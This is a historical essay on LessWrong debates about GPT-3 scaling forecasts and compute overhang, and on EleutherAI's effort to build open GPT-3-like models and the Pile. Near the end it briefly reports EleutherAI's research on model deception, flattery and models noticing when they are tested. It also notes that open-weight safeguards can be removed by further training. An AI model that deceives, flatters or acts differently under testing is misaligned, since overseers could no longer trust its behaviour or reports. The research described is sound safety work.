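In July 2020 the user orthonormal wrote "Developmental Stages of GPTs", a post that came close to the strong scaling hypothesis. He had thought that AI with an impact the size of the Industrial Revolution was one or two conceptual breakthroughs away. GPT-3 made him suspect that no breakthrough was needed, and that GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be enough. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had almost the same design, so scale probably explained anything that only GPT-3 could do. The remaining abilities might also come from scale, in stages like those of a child's development. But comparing two models can't show how many stages are left, and orthonormal said he was very uncertain about this.

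Other users looked for an answer in OpenAI's test scores. *Predictions for GPT-N* examined 63 tests and judged the shape of each curve, mostly by eye. About half seemed to be levelling off, including LAMBADA and the high-school English exams. The rest, including trivia and arithmetic, seemed likely to keep improving. One reply pointed out that accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so scores had to level off on tests where GPT-3 already did very well, such as LAMBADA. Another user, who seems to have been a translator, objected that translation scores measure how closely a sentence matches a reference version, and so did not reflect GPT-3's ability to translate Chinese poetry idiomatically and explain its historical allusions.

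Lukas Finnveden did this more carefully in December 2020, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He rescaled each test so that 0% meant guessing and 100% meant the best possible score, and plotted the results against loss instead of model size. Most tests improved smoothly and at similar rates as loss fell, but only the largest models made much progress on arithmetic, word scrambles and a set of logic questions designed to defeat language models. He then extended the trends with S-shaped curves, which are steepest at 50% and flatten towards the top, and used a scaling law to convert loss into parameters, data and compute.

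He concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, or about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought 100,000 to a million times was more likely, which would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion in 2020 but perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion after five to ten years of better chips and methods. Even then, he expected the model to be able to automate work such as customer service and routine programming, but probably not to transform the world. GPT-3's overall performance was roughly in line with the trend from smaller models, which made him less inclined to expect that slightly more scale would suddenly improve a wide range of abilities. Finnveden (2023) added two posts comparing his curves with newer models.

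Finnveden also found a flaw in Gwern's estimate that human-level prediction would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. Gwern had used LAMBADA to measure how far GPT-3 was from human performance, but assumed that the gap would close only as fast as loss on ordinary text fell. GPT-3's loss on LAMBADA was falling much faster.

### Jones's overhang argument

If the next step needed only money, companies might take it soon. Orthonormal had found some comfort in rapid scaling because it "at least reduces the chance of a hardware overhang". Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, replied with *Are we in an AI overhang?* in July 2020. He feared that the overhang already existed and that GPT-3 would prompt companies such as Google and Facebook to start projects 100 times larger within months.

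Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on equipment and buildings. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from market. Jones concluded that spending $1 billion on a model 100 times larger was entirely plausible.

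He also thought that computing could become much cheaper. His two price estimates assume that a company uses each chip for a year, and GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days give the last two columns:

| Chip | Price | Operations per second | Cost of a petaflop/s-day | GPT-3 | 1,000 times GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100, for data centres | $10,000 | 30 trillion | about $1,000 | $3.6 million | $3.6 billion |
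| Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, for gaming | $1,000 | 125 trillion | about $25 | $91,000 | $91 million |

Jones recognised that the bottom row is a limit nobody could reach in practice, since it leaves out the difficulty of making so many chips work together. He settled on about $1 billion for a model 1,000 times GPT-3's scale, between the two estimates.

He considered several other obstacles and thought most were manageable. A model trained with 1,000 times the compute would need about 10 trillion tokens, but the world's 130 million books contain more words than that. GPT-3 had used about $5 million worth of chips, or 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so several companies scaling up 100-fold at once could exhaust the supply. Running the larger model might cost $2 a page, which is still cheap compared with a human writer.

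One reader raised the more basic problem that OpenAI had expected its scaling laws to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, and GPT-3 had already used more than a third of that. Jones replied that he found it strange nobody else had mentioned this. Gwern thought the estimate was very vague and the limit could be anywhere from 10,000 to a million petaflop/s-days. He added that GPT-3's ability to take in longer passages had probably raised the limit.

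Jones had better evidence that companies could afford to scale than that they would want to. He called GPT-3 the first AI system with "obvious, immediate, transformative economic value", but when a reader asked for a source, he could offer only a collection of examples and OpenAI's website. Some examples were impressive, but they were demonstrations, and no business had yet made much money from the model.

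About nine months later, a commenter pointed out that nobody had announced a project with anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones, who later joined Anthropic, replied that he now considered his post "pretty 'shrill'" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. He still believed that much larger budgets were possible, but persuading the people who controlled them was evidently harder than he had thought. He had wrongly assumed that others would react to GPT-3 as strongly as he had, and he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He was "not unhappy" to have been wrong. By outside estimates, even GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used somewhat less than 100 times GPT-3's compute.

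Users in the thread also argued about what would happen if such a model succeeded. Gwern was alarmed that a network costs so much more to train than to run. Another user found this reassuring, because it meant an AI could not quickly retrain itself. Gwern answered that it wouldn't have to, because its owner could run thousands of copies, teach it new tasks with a few examples, or use it to train much smaller models that did nearly as well.

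### Whether scaling, or advertising it, was harmful

Some people on LessWrong had accused OpenAI of making AI more dangerous long before GPT-3. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a 2017 post, argued that if anything could be done at the time about the risks of superintelligent AI, OpenAI was making them worse. People had called for work on giving AI the right goals before anyone rushed to make it more powerful, and the post described OpenAI as a harmful response to that warning.

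In August 2020 the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi asked LessWrong whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase the risk of human extinction. One user argued that OpenAI's work made later progress smoother, because a laboratory that uses as much compute as it can afford now leaves less unused hardware for somebody to exploit suddenly later. The user also argued that the field was heading towards bigger models anyway. Nvidia had trained one almost as a side project, and other companies would reach any given size at most a few years after OpenAI. The user thought it better for OpenAI to get there in 2024 than for somebody else to get there in 2026.

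A reply pointed out that this assumes scaling runs into diminishing returns before it produces AGI. If AGI comes first, there is no later period to make smoother, and OpenAI has only brought the danger forward. Gwern also disputed that a few years were unimportant. For someone like Legg, who expected AGI around 2028, a few years were a large part of the time left. He also did not think companies take obvious opportunities promptly. Many of them could have afforded something like AlexNet years earlier, but nobody built it until the hardware cost about $1,000.

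The case against OpenAI was therefore strongest if Gwern was right that the other laboratories lacked only conviction. By proving that scale worked, OpenAI might then have given them that conviction years early, and an essay explaining the proof might have done the same. If rivals were going to scale up anyway, OpenAI had made little difference by going first, and Gwern's writing had made even less.

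Other answers were more about people than compute. Shimi worried that GPT-3 was so impressive that students would go into AI without thinking much about safety. A former employee of MIRI, as Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute was later called, said the answer depended on what OpenAI was compared with, since its researchers would presumably work elsewhere if it disappeared. He also thought many researchers pick up their views on such questions from the people they have lunch with, so people who took safety seriously should consider working at OpenAI.

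Users had already discussed whether to publicize Jones's post in the comments under it, where Gwern had left a comment that became the core of his essay's passage on the laboratories. When one user offered to share the post on Reddit and Hacker News, another objected that it was "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete" with OpenAI. Jones replied that technology executives could easily ask themselves why a competitor had something they didn't, and that OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 was much more likely to prompt that question than anything on a forum. The objector was not convinced, arguing that carmakers could also have thought of switching to electric cars at any time in the previous 15 years but had been very slow to act.

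Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, considered the same danger before featuring the post and emailing it to subscribers, but decided that doing so added little risk. As far as he could tell, the idea was already fairly common among machine-learning researchers, and an open discussion might help people coordinate. Jones's post had also already spread to other sites, including Slashdot, which covers technology news. All of these were guesses about what executives would read and do, and nobody in the thread named a company that had changed its plans.

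### Cotra's forecast and Yudkowsky's objection

Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the research on AI safety. In September 2020 she posted a long draft report on LessWrong that forecast when people would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Like Moravec, she started from the brain's computing power, but she asked how much computing power it takes to train a mind, while he had mainly asked how much it takes to run one.

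In her main calculation, she assumed that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that an AI would need ten times as many. At roughly ten operations per parameter, that gives a network of 10¹⁵ parameters, almost 6,000 times as many as GPT-3. She then used scaling trends from earlier machine-learning projects to estimate how much data such a network would need. The result is very roughly:

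training compute ≈ 10³⁰ × H operations

H, the "horizon", is how many seconds of activity it takes to find out whether the model did well. It is about one for predicting the next word. If an AI has to learn by running projects that last hours, H is in the thousands, and the AI gets much less feedback for the same amount of computing. With H at one, the formula gives about three million times GPT-3's compute, which is close to Gwern's 2.2 million, although he had started from test scores rather than the brain.

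Cotra combined several such estimates because she didn't know which was right. The lowest, 10²⁴ operations, was the computing a human brain does from birth to adulthood, and GPT-3's training had already used about a third of that. The highest, 10⁴¹, was her estimate of the computing done by all nervous systems over the history of evolution. She also assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper, that better methods would halve the compute needed every two or three years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and keep growing. From these she estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. The date depended heavily on how much weight she gave each estimate, because they spanned 17 orders of magnitude.

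Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in December 2021, in the post "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the amount of a resource the brain uses is almost no guide to how much a machine will use, because the machine will work differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that AGI would arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought the same applied to operations per second. New methods could reduce the compute required by an unpredictable amount. He also noted that people tend to predict AGI about 30 years from whenever they make the forecast, as Cotra had.

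This is a strong objection to basing the size of the network on the brain. It is less effective against the part of the calculation based on measurements of neural networks, though those measured loss and not the ability to transform an economy. Yudkowsky refused to give a date, but he made clear that he thought 2050 was too late, so the dispute was not between an optimist about scaling and a pessimist. In 2022, Cotra brought her own median forward to 2040.

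### The enthusiasts' argument in four steps

Nostalgebraist returned to the subject with a draft from July 2021, which he published unfinished that November as *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). By then he thought that nearly everyone was either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough. He set out the enthusiasts' argument, as Gwern and others had made it, in four steps:

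1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data, without any new ideas.
2. It could fall all the way to the randomness of text itself, where there are no patterns left to learn.
3. A model that had learned every pattern would have a large share of all human abilities, because it could predict anything from a textbook on advanced mathematics to a debate among leading economists.
4. Models get smarter quickly enough along the way for this to matter.

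Nostalgebraist accepted everything except the claim about speed. He argued that most of the abilities that matter might depend on the last tiny fraction of the loss, and that reaching it might take 10 times the compute or 10¹⁰⁰ times. In his view, the enthusiasts' only real evidence was that GPT-3 seemed much smarter than GPT-2, and he did not think anyone had measured this properly.

Researchers testing whether a mouse can solve a maze can motivate it with food at the end. A language model has learned only to continue text, including text by people who make mistakes, so a wrong answer may mean that it misjudged what kind of text it was continuing. Testing a model with prompts can therefore underestimate its ability. It can also exaggerate the benefit of scale, because a larger model is better both at guessing what the user wants and at doing it.

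He took an example from janus, a pseudonymous writer who had experimented with GPT-3's translations from French. When GPT-3 did badly without example translations in the prompt, it had often repeated the French or started a new line instead of translating. With a clearer instruction, it did about as well without examples as with many. The examples had apparently made the task clear without improving the model's French.

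Training a model further on a task is like putting food in the maze. After such training, BERT-Large did about as well on most tests as GPT-3 did from prompts, although it was 500 times smaller. Nostalgebraist concluded that either GPT-3 was far more capable than anyone had shown, or its extra size had added very little. He wrote that nobody knew which, but added a correction before publishing because researchers had found a way, in March 2021, to tune the input to GPT models that made them competitive with BERT models of similar size. He knew of no such test on a model as large as GPT-3.

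He also had a theory of why scaling would not produce sudden leaps. Because loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the right word, raising that probability from 1% to 2% reduces the loss by one bit, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore tends to fix a model's worst weaknesses first, and the model becomes passable at everything before it is excellent at anything. OpenAI had reported that models with 100 million parameters named George Washington as every president, and that it took 3 billion to get the order right. But when nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 models a list of presidents to continue, even the small ones often ranked the right name among their ten best guesses.

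His other evidence came from his own use of language models. He ran a program that wrote posts on Tumblr, a blogging site, and had moved it from a model with 774 million parameters to ones with 1.5, 2.7 and 6.1 billion. Each change was barely noticeable, though together they made the program seem a little smarter. He had read tens of thousands of samples and thought larger models simply went longer before writing something absurd. In one GPT-3 sample, a summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and is later alive in the hospital wing. He expected GPT-4 to make this kind of mistake a little less often.

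Janus replied that a steady fall in a model's error rate can suddenly make it reliable enough for a company to use. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time almost never succeeds. At 99% it succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Nostalgebraist had not thought of this argument and suggested that it might explain GPT-3's sudden improvement in arithmetic, if the network adds numbers in several steps, one layer after another. But he asked why ordinary writing, which also takes many steps, improved so gradually, and answered that most wrong words in a story are only odd and do not ruin it.

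Before publishing the draft, he added another note with evidence against his argument. Early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, showed scores rising smoothly on two tasks but jumping at about 100 billion parameters on two others. He also warned that he no longer endorsed everything in the draft. Its boldest forecast was that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that their abstract reasoning would not amount to much. Later models have clearly proved this wrong, though much of their reasoning ability comes from reinforcement learning, which his argument about pretraining did not cover.

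## EleutherAI and the attempt to rebuild GPT-3 in the open, 2020 to 2023

Most people who argued about GPT-3 on LessWrong could not examine the model itself, because OpenAI sold access to it over the internet but kept its parameters and training data private. In July 2020 a group of volunteers, soon known as EleutherAI, set out to build an equivalent that anyone could download. They never trained a model as large as GPT-3, but they released a widely used dataset and a series of models that were, for a time, the largest of their kind available to the public.

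### How the group began

EleutherAI's *FAQ* dates the group's start to 3 July 2020, on a Discord server called TPU Podcast. Connor Leahy posted a link to Google's paper on GShard, its very large translation model, and proposed to "give OpenAI a run for their money like the good ol' days". Leo Gao replied, "this but unironically". They and Sid Black soon opened their own server, first called LibreAI and then EleutherAI, from the Greek word for liberty. In a podcast interview, the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, Leahy explained that everyone was stuck at home and bored during the pandemic.

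The "good old days" were probably 2019, when Leahy, still a student, built his own version of GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding the full model. He decided not to release it after people at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, persuaded him that releasing it would set a bad precedent.

EleutherAI began on a machine-learning Discord server belonging to Shawn Presser, who had worked with Gwern on the chess-playing GPT-2. It did not grow out of LessWrong, as people often say, though its founders shared some of the site's ideas. *EleutherAI* (2022), a paper by Phang, Bradley and colleagues about how the group worked, describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. EleutherAI (2021) collected members' recollections in a history of its first year. One member had come from a Reddit post. Another, Shivanshu Purohit, had come from a different machine-learning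 server and wrote that he had never focused on AI safety until he joined.

The founders, however, knew LessWrong's ideas well. Leahy set the group's direction on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. When Gwern visited the new server early on, Black greeted him with "Welcome to the tensorflow mesh wastelands", a reference to the software they were struggling with. Members published their first safety essay on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work. In 2022 Leahy said he had deliberately made EleutherAI a place where people respected the norms of machine-learning researchers but treated alignment as a serious, high-status subject. Many members therefore came to LessWrong's concerns through EleutherAI.

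It is less clear whether Gwern's essay helped start the project. In the group's history, its members mock the "scaling-deniers" who were unimpressed by GPT-3, which sounds a lot like Gwern, but they wrote it a year later and name GPT-3 and the GShard paper as what prompted them. Leahy told VentureBeat in early 2021 that he considered GPT-3 strong evidence that current techniques might be enough to build powerful models. Anyone who thought that and couldn't get GPT-3 had a good reason to try to build a similar model, even without reading the essay.

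Accounts of the group's motives also differ. In its 2021 history, EleutherAI called safety research a primary motivation from the start. Stella Biderman, a mathematician who became its head, told the US Senate that the founders expected technology like GPT-3 to be the future of AI and felt that withholding it stifled innovation and research into its limits and biases. These motives are compatible, but only the interest in safety research is distinctive of LessWrong.

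### Borrowed computers

Leahy still had free use of Google's AI chips, TPUs, through a Google programme for researchers, though Google could take them back at any moment for other work. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the volunteers used a Google library called Mesh TensorFlow to split the calculation across many. They named their program GPT-Neo. By late October 2020 they had started training a model with 100 billion parameters to check that the code could handle it, but the largest model they had finished training had 1.3 billion, slightly fewer than GPT-2.

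People kept suggesting that EleutherAI pool volunteers' home graphics cards for training. Its members rejected the idea because the calculation is too dense and sensitive to spread over such a network, they doubted that enough people would join to beat the computing power the group already had, and a malicious participant could corrupt the training.

The team concluded that training a model like GPT-3 on the free TPUs would take more than two years. Around Christmas 2020, CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out graphics chips, offered to supply the hardware without charge. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, publish the finished model and make a smaller version that was cheaper to run. CoreWeave wanted a model that its customers could use, and according to Biderman it also liked the idea of breaking the monopoly that Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3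 gave it. EleutherAI hoped to have its model ready as early as August 2021.

### The Pile

OpenAI had described GPT-3's training text only in outline, so EleutherAI had to collect its own. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 collections of mostly English text into a dataset of 825 gibibytes (about 886 gigabytes, though people usually write 825 GB).

| Source | Size in GiB | Share of training text |
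|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 227 | 18.1% |
| Biomedical papers | 90 | 14.4% |
| Books3, a collection of books | 101 | 12.1% |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 63 | 10.0% |
| Preprints, mainly in mathematics, physics and computer science | 56 | 9.0% |
| Program code from GitHub | 95 | 7.6% |
| US court opinions | 51 | 6.1% |
| Questions and answers from Stack Exchange | 32 | 5.1% |
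| Fourteen others, including patents, subtitles, Wikipedia and Enron's emails | 109 | 17.6% |

Each source's share of the Pile isn't exactly proportional to its size because the team, like OpenAI, repeated the sources it trusted most. One pass through the Pile includes three passes through Wikipedia. But Common Crawl, GPT-3's main source, makes up less than a fifth of the Pile. Gao and colleagues thought a varied collection would teach a model more, and they added code and mathematics problems to make models better at both.

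Common Crawl also offers its pages as plain text, but the volunteers found the quality very poor, so they used a program to extract the main text from the raw web pages, leaving out menus and other clutter, and then filtered the result. For the Reddit collection, they copied OpenAI's method for WebText. They also tried to remove duplicate documents. They left out Discord conversations because the people in them had not expected to be in a public dataset. They were less careful about copyright and included Books3, which Presser had made available and which came from a private file-sharing site.

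To test the Pile, EleutherAI trained models the size of GPT-2 on it and on two versions of Common Crawl. The model trained on the Pile was better at predicting all 22 kinds of text in the Pile, as expected, since its training data included them. It also did better on separate tests.

Gao and colleagues also measured how well OpenAI's models predicted the Pile, using bits per byte, which allows fair comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently. GPT-3's error fell steadily with size, even on kinds of text that OpenAI had not deliberately collected, and the team saw no diminishing returns. But OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of the four versions it sold, so the team guessed 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. Gao later revised the first three to 0.35, 1.3 and 6.7 billion. If the revised sizes are right, the same improvement took a much larger increase in size, and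 the real curve is shallower than the published one.

### GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B

The volunteers trained two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on the Pile. They thought of the models as practice and left them on their hard drives for months before releasing them on 21 March 2021. The interest in the models surprised the volunteers.

While EleutherAI waited for CoreWeave's chips, Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki used the spare TPUs to train a larger model, GPT-J. Wang wrote simpler software for it, and EleutherAI released the 6-billion-parameter model in June 2021. It performed about as well as the GPT-3 model of similar size.

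GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters, came out on 9 February 2022, a week after CoreWeave's customers got access to it. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that training took 1,830 hours, or 76 days, on 96 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Testing different training settings at full size was impractical, so the volunteers took most of them from OpenAI's paper. For the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters, they chose a value between those OpenAI had reported for models with 13 and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI's paper was therefore detailed enough to guide their training even without the code. The volunteers also made a mistake in one part of the network and noticed it too late to restart, but small-scale experiments suggested that it did no harm.

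Black and colleagues tested their models and OpenAI's with the same program, giving no examples in the prompt. These are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | GPT-J, 6 billion | GPT-3, 6.7 billion | GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 68.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 64.0 | 64.9 | 66.1 | 69.9 |
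| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 17.0 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Harder school science (ARC) | 34.0 | 33.4 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| Two-digit addition | 23.8 | 2.5 | 57.0 | 76.9 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 21.6 | 7.6 | 68.0 | 58.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 8.8 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 34.2 |

(Some scores are far from the ones OpenAI published for GPT-3, especially on trivia, so only comparisons within the table are safe.)

On the first four tests, GPT-NeoX-20B scored between a quarter and a half of the way from the smaller GPT-3 model to the full one. Its size would suggest about that result, since 20 billion parameters is a third of the way from 6.7 billion to 175 billion on a logarithmic scale. EleutherAI used different data and software from OpenAI but its model roughly matched OpenAI's trend, which is good evidence that the trend was not peculiar to OpenAI.

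Arithmetic did not fit the trend. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-NeoX-20B got 99% of two-digit additions right and 60% of three-digit ones. GPT-J, with less than a third of the parameters, got 88% and 36%. An open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, trained on different text, got 5% of the two-digit additions and almost none of the three-digit ones. In OpenAI's tests, models had suddenly improved at arithmetic between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the size at which this happens depends heavily on the training text. Black and colleagues suspected that the mathematics in the Pile was responsible.

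EleutherAI's researchers warned against concluding that their models had learned to add in general. Other researchers had searched the Pile, the dataset GPT-J was trained on, and found that the model did best on the sums that appeared there most often. This counted against Gwern's account of how networks learn addition. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the same check on GPT-3, because its training data was not public.

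### How far short the largest model fell

The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the training compute. GPT-NeoX-20B trained for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each.

| | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3 | GPT-3 relative to GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 20 billion | 175 billion | 8.8 times |
| Training tokens | 472 billion | 300 billion | 0.6 times |
| Operations | 5.7 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.5 times |
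| Petaflop/s-days | 656 | 3,640 | 5.5 times |

EleutherAI reached about 11% of GPT-3's size and 18% of its training compute. By the formula that Gwern took from OpenAI, EleutherAI's run should end with a loss of about 1.88 nats, compared with 1.73 for GPT-3.

The hardware figures give a somewhat higher total. The 96 chips averaged 117 trillion operations per second each, for a combined 7.4 × 10²² operations over 1,830 hours. The difference is probably due to a setting that saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. This raises the number of operations per parameter per token from six to about eight but doesn't train the model any further.

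These numbers largely explain why no model with 175 billion parameters followed. At the same efficiency, training GPT-3 would have kept the 96 chips running continuously for about 14 months. By mid-2021 the group had software that could handle such a model, but a worldwide chip shortage was delaying the hardware. EleutherAI's *Announcing 20B* (2022) describes a year of late shipments and "aggressively boring debugging". The volunteers also could not afford to test GPT-3 with examples in the prompt, because OpenAI charged for every query.

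EleutherAI's members were also running out of free time. Phang and colleagues admitted that members often lost interest in a project or delivered their part late. Leahy later compared getting anything done to herding very clever cats, and said that tedious jobs such as fixing bugs often went undone once the pandemic eased and people had social lives again.

By the middle of 2022, EleutherAI had less reason to continue trying to rebuild GPT-3. Meta trained a copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, and gave researchers access to it in May. BigScience, a much larger collaboration, released a 176-billion-parameter model that summer. DeepMind had also shown that 175 billion parameters was an inefficient size. By its formula, a model with about 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3's loss with a third of the compute if it trained on four times as much text.

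Leahy had expected smaller groups to fall behind. He told VentureBeat in early 2021 that if bigger models perform better, whoever has the biggest computer will have the best model, and that he wished this weren't so.

### The case for releasing a large model

Some of the people most worried about AI thought EleutherAI was reckless. The group answered them in EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*.

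Its main argument was that some safety research requires a large model and full access to it. A researcher who wants to know how a network reaches its answers has to look at the parameters, which OpenAI did not allow. Some abilities, such as learning from examples in the prompt, are hard to study in small models because small models barely have them. EleutherAI took very seriously the possibility that the first transformative AI would be a scaled-up Transformer with no radically new idea in it. If so, the time to study Transformers was before they became dangerous, and GPT-3 had plainly not ended the world. The group added that it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. (This is the size that Cotra's main calculation had given for a transformative network.)

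EleutherAI also argued that more than 99% of the damage was done when OpenAI published its paper. "The only secret was that it was possible", its members wrote, a point Gwern had taken from Norbert Wiener. Companies in the United States, China and South Korea were already training similar models. The group expected nearly all the harm to come from the tiny fraction of dangerous actors with enough money to train a model themselves.

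EleutherAI thought that withholding language models would not protect anyone from propaganda. It argued that troll farms were cheap and already at work, and that society had learned to live with faked photographs without banning Photoshop.

Black and colleagues added that the leading laboratories would gain little from GPT-NeoX-20B because they had better models. But they said their argument depended on the circumstances of this release, and asked others to think again before releasing anything stronger.

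The argument about access for researchers has held up best. The claim that the secret was already out was right about large companies but too broad about everyone else. EleutherAI wrote that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, "then just about anyone can", but the volunteers then failed to build one. By September 2022 there were about a dozen models resembling GPT-3, and companies or well-funded collaborations had apparently built all of them. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a study of how the technology spread, identifies donated computing as the most important help for groups with few resources and gives CoreWeave's donation to EleutherAI as its first key example. So an open release did put the models within reach of people who could not have built them. Whether that was bad depends on whether such people cause very little of the harm, which EleutherAI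 assumed without offering evidence.

Black and colleagues' argument that a release mostly benefits people with less money does not work for data such as the Pile. Laboratories with better models had no use for GPT-J, but they could use a large, clean dataset, and some did. Black and colleagues themselves reported that Jurassic-1, a commercial model about the size of GPT-3, had been trained on the Pile.

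Another objection was that EleutherAI drew attention to scaling. If the vital information was that scaling worked, the group was spreading it by repeatedly proving it in public. Leahy replied in 2022 that critics had forgotten how quickly OpenAI's competitors understood GPT-3. In his view, everyone at Google Brain and DeepMind knew scaling worked, and only the alignment community was slow to notice.

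LessWrong users argued about this again that year. One defender of the group asked what the founders could have done once the project was under way, short of telling people who had worked for months that they couldn't publish. Another user replied that this kind of momentum is a typical way for people to end up creating catastrophic risks. The defender also guessed at the group's net effect, using the harm done by the GPT-3 paper as the unit, and got a total between −1 and +3.3. Publishing GPT-J accounted for between −0.4 and +0.2 of that, or roughly zero. Nearly all the benefit in the estimate came from people who had become interested in alignment through EleutherAI, which the published case for release hardly mentions.

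### What Leahy has said since

By 2022 Leahy was less sure about the releases. He said releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, but he didn't think it was, because researchers had used it in work he admired, including a study of how to find and edit individual facts inside a model. He also said he had learned far more from building and examining large models than he could have from reading about them. When people in the alignment field asked him to name three experiments that needed a large model, he thought they were missing the point.

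He denied that EleutherAI had ever believed in publishing everything. He said it had been the first to discover at least two ways of making models more capable, including having the model write out its reasoning step by step, and had kept them quiet for a time. His account fits poorly with Phang and colleagues' description of a group that does its research entirely in public, though they too said that some things should stay private.

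Leahy's new company, Conjecture, kept its research secret by default. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he ran it until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. His decision about GPT-2 shows that he was already worried about the technology in 2019, but his work at ControlAI is a change from 2021, when he told VentureBeat that nothing could really be done about ever larger models.

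### Who used the models and data

Companies started selling products based on the models almost immediately. CoreWeave (2022) announced GPT-NeoX-20B together with GooseAI, a service that ran language models for paying customers, and NovelAI, a company known for its story-writing program. The Pile was used more widely, and CoreWeave named the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence among the institutions that trained models on it.

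Researchers used the models to study how networks memorise their training text and where they store facts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked with GPT-Neo. The models also figured in the dispute on LessWrong, since GPT-Neo and GPT-J were the last two models nostalgebraist used to run his Tumblr program.

The group's testing program, the Evaluation Harness, may have been as useful as any of its models. It runs many tests on any language model in the same way, so scores can be compared, and it became a standard tool for evaluating open models.

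### Offshoots and other volunteer projects

Several groups left EleutherAI to work on their own. Leahy and Black founded Conjecture to work on alignment. Louis Castricato started CarperAI, which trained models on human preferences, and Tanishq Abraham started MedARC for medical uses of AI. In January 2021, Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide began rebuilding AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, on EleutherAI's server. Their project grew into a separate community called OpenBioML.

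Volunteers had copied OpenAI's work before. In 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen made OpenWebText, an open version of GPT-2's training data, on which EleutherAI trained its earliest models. LAION, another volunteer group, collected very large sets of captioned images and supported the makers of DALL-E Mini, a small imitation of OpenAI's image generator. A programmer known as BlinkDL developed RWKV, a recurrent language model, an older type that Gwern thought would also have worked.

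BigScience, whose model was BLOOM, came closest to what EleutherAI had set out to do. More than 1,000 researchers from 250 institutions took part, many of them unpaid, but the AI company Hugging Face organised the project and French state agencies paid for more than $3 million worth of computing. Its computing budget was a million hours on A100 chips, whereas training GPT-NeoX-20B took about 176,000. BigScience also worked on an invitation-only chat server, while anyone could read and join almost every discussion at EleutherAI.

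### From volunteers to an institute

In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute. It said in the announcement that its biggest problem was that people could not keep doing advanced research on top of a forty-hour working week. More than twenty regular contributors now worked on research full time. Biderman took over leadership with Purohit and Curtis Huebner, and Leahy joined the board. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists the funders as CoreWeave, Hugging Face, Stability AI, Lambda, Canva and Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub.

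The new institute stopped trying to match the largest models, because its members had wanted a large model to study and other groups were now releasing such models. It trained Pythia, a family of smaller models published in 2023 with copies saved throughout training and a record of the order of the training data. Researchers can use these to find when a model gains an ability and what data it had been trained on by then.

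As of December 2026, EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers, and still does most of its work on a public Discord server. It reports more than 100 million downloads of its models and more than 200 research papers. In 2025 it released the Common Pile, a successor to the Pile that contains only openly licensed and public-domain text and so avoids the copyright problem with Books3. The institute also studies deception and flattery in models, and whether models can tell when someone is testing them. With FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, it runs a programme on making open-weight models safer during pretraining. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further and remove its safeguards, so EleutherAI is trying to develop safeguards that survive further training.

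## What moved the laboratories, and whom the essays reached

After GPT-3, Gwern expected most laboratories to carry on much as before. But by May 2022, DeepMind, Google and Meta had each trained a language model at least as large, and several of OpenAI's strongest believers in scaling had left to start their own company. People at these laboratories have since mostly attributed their decisions to OpenAI's results or, later, to the success of ChatGPT. The clearest evidence that Gwern's essay mattered comes from people who read it as outsiders and then joined the laboratories.

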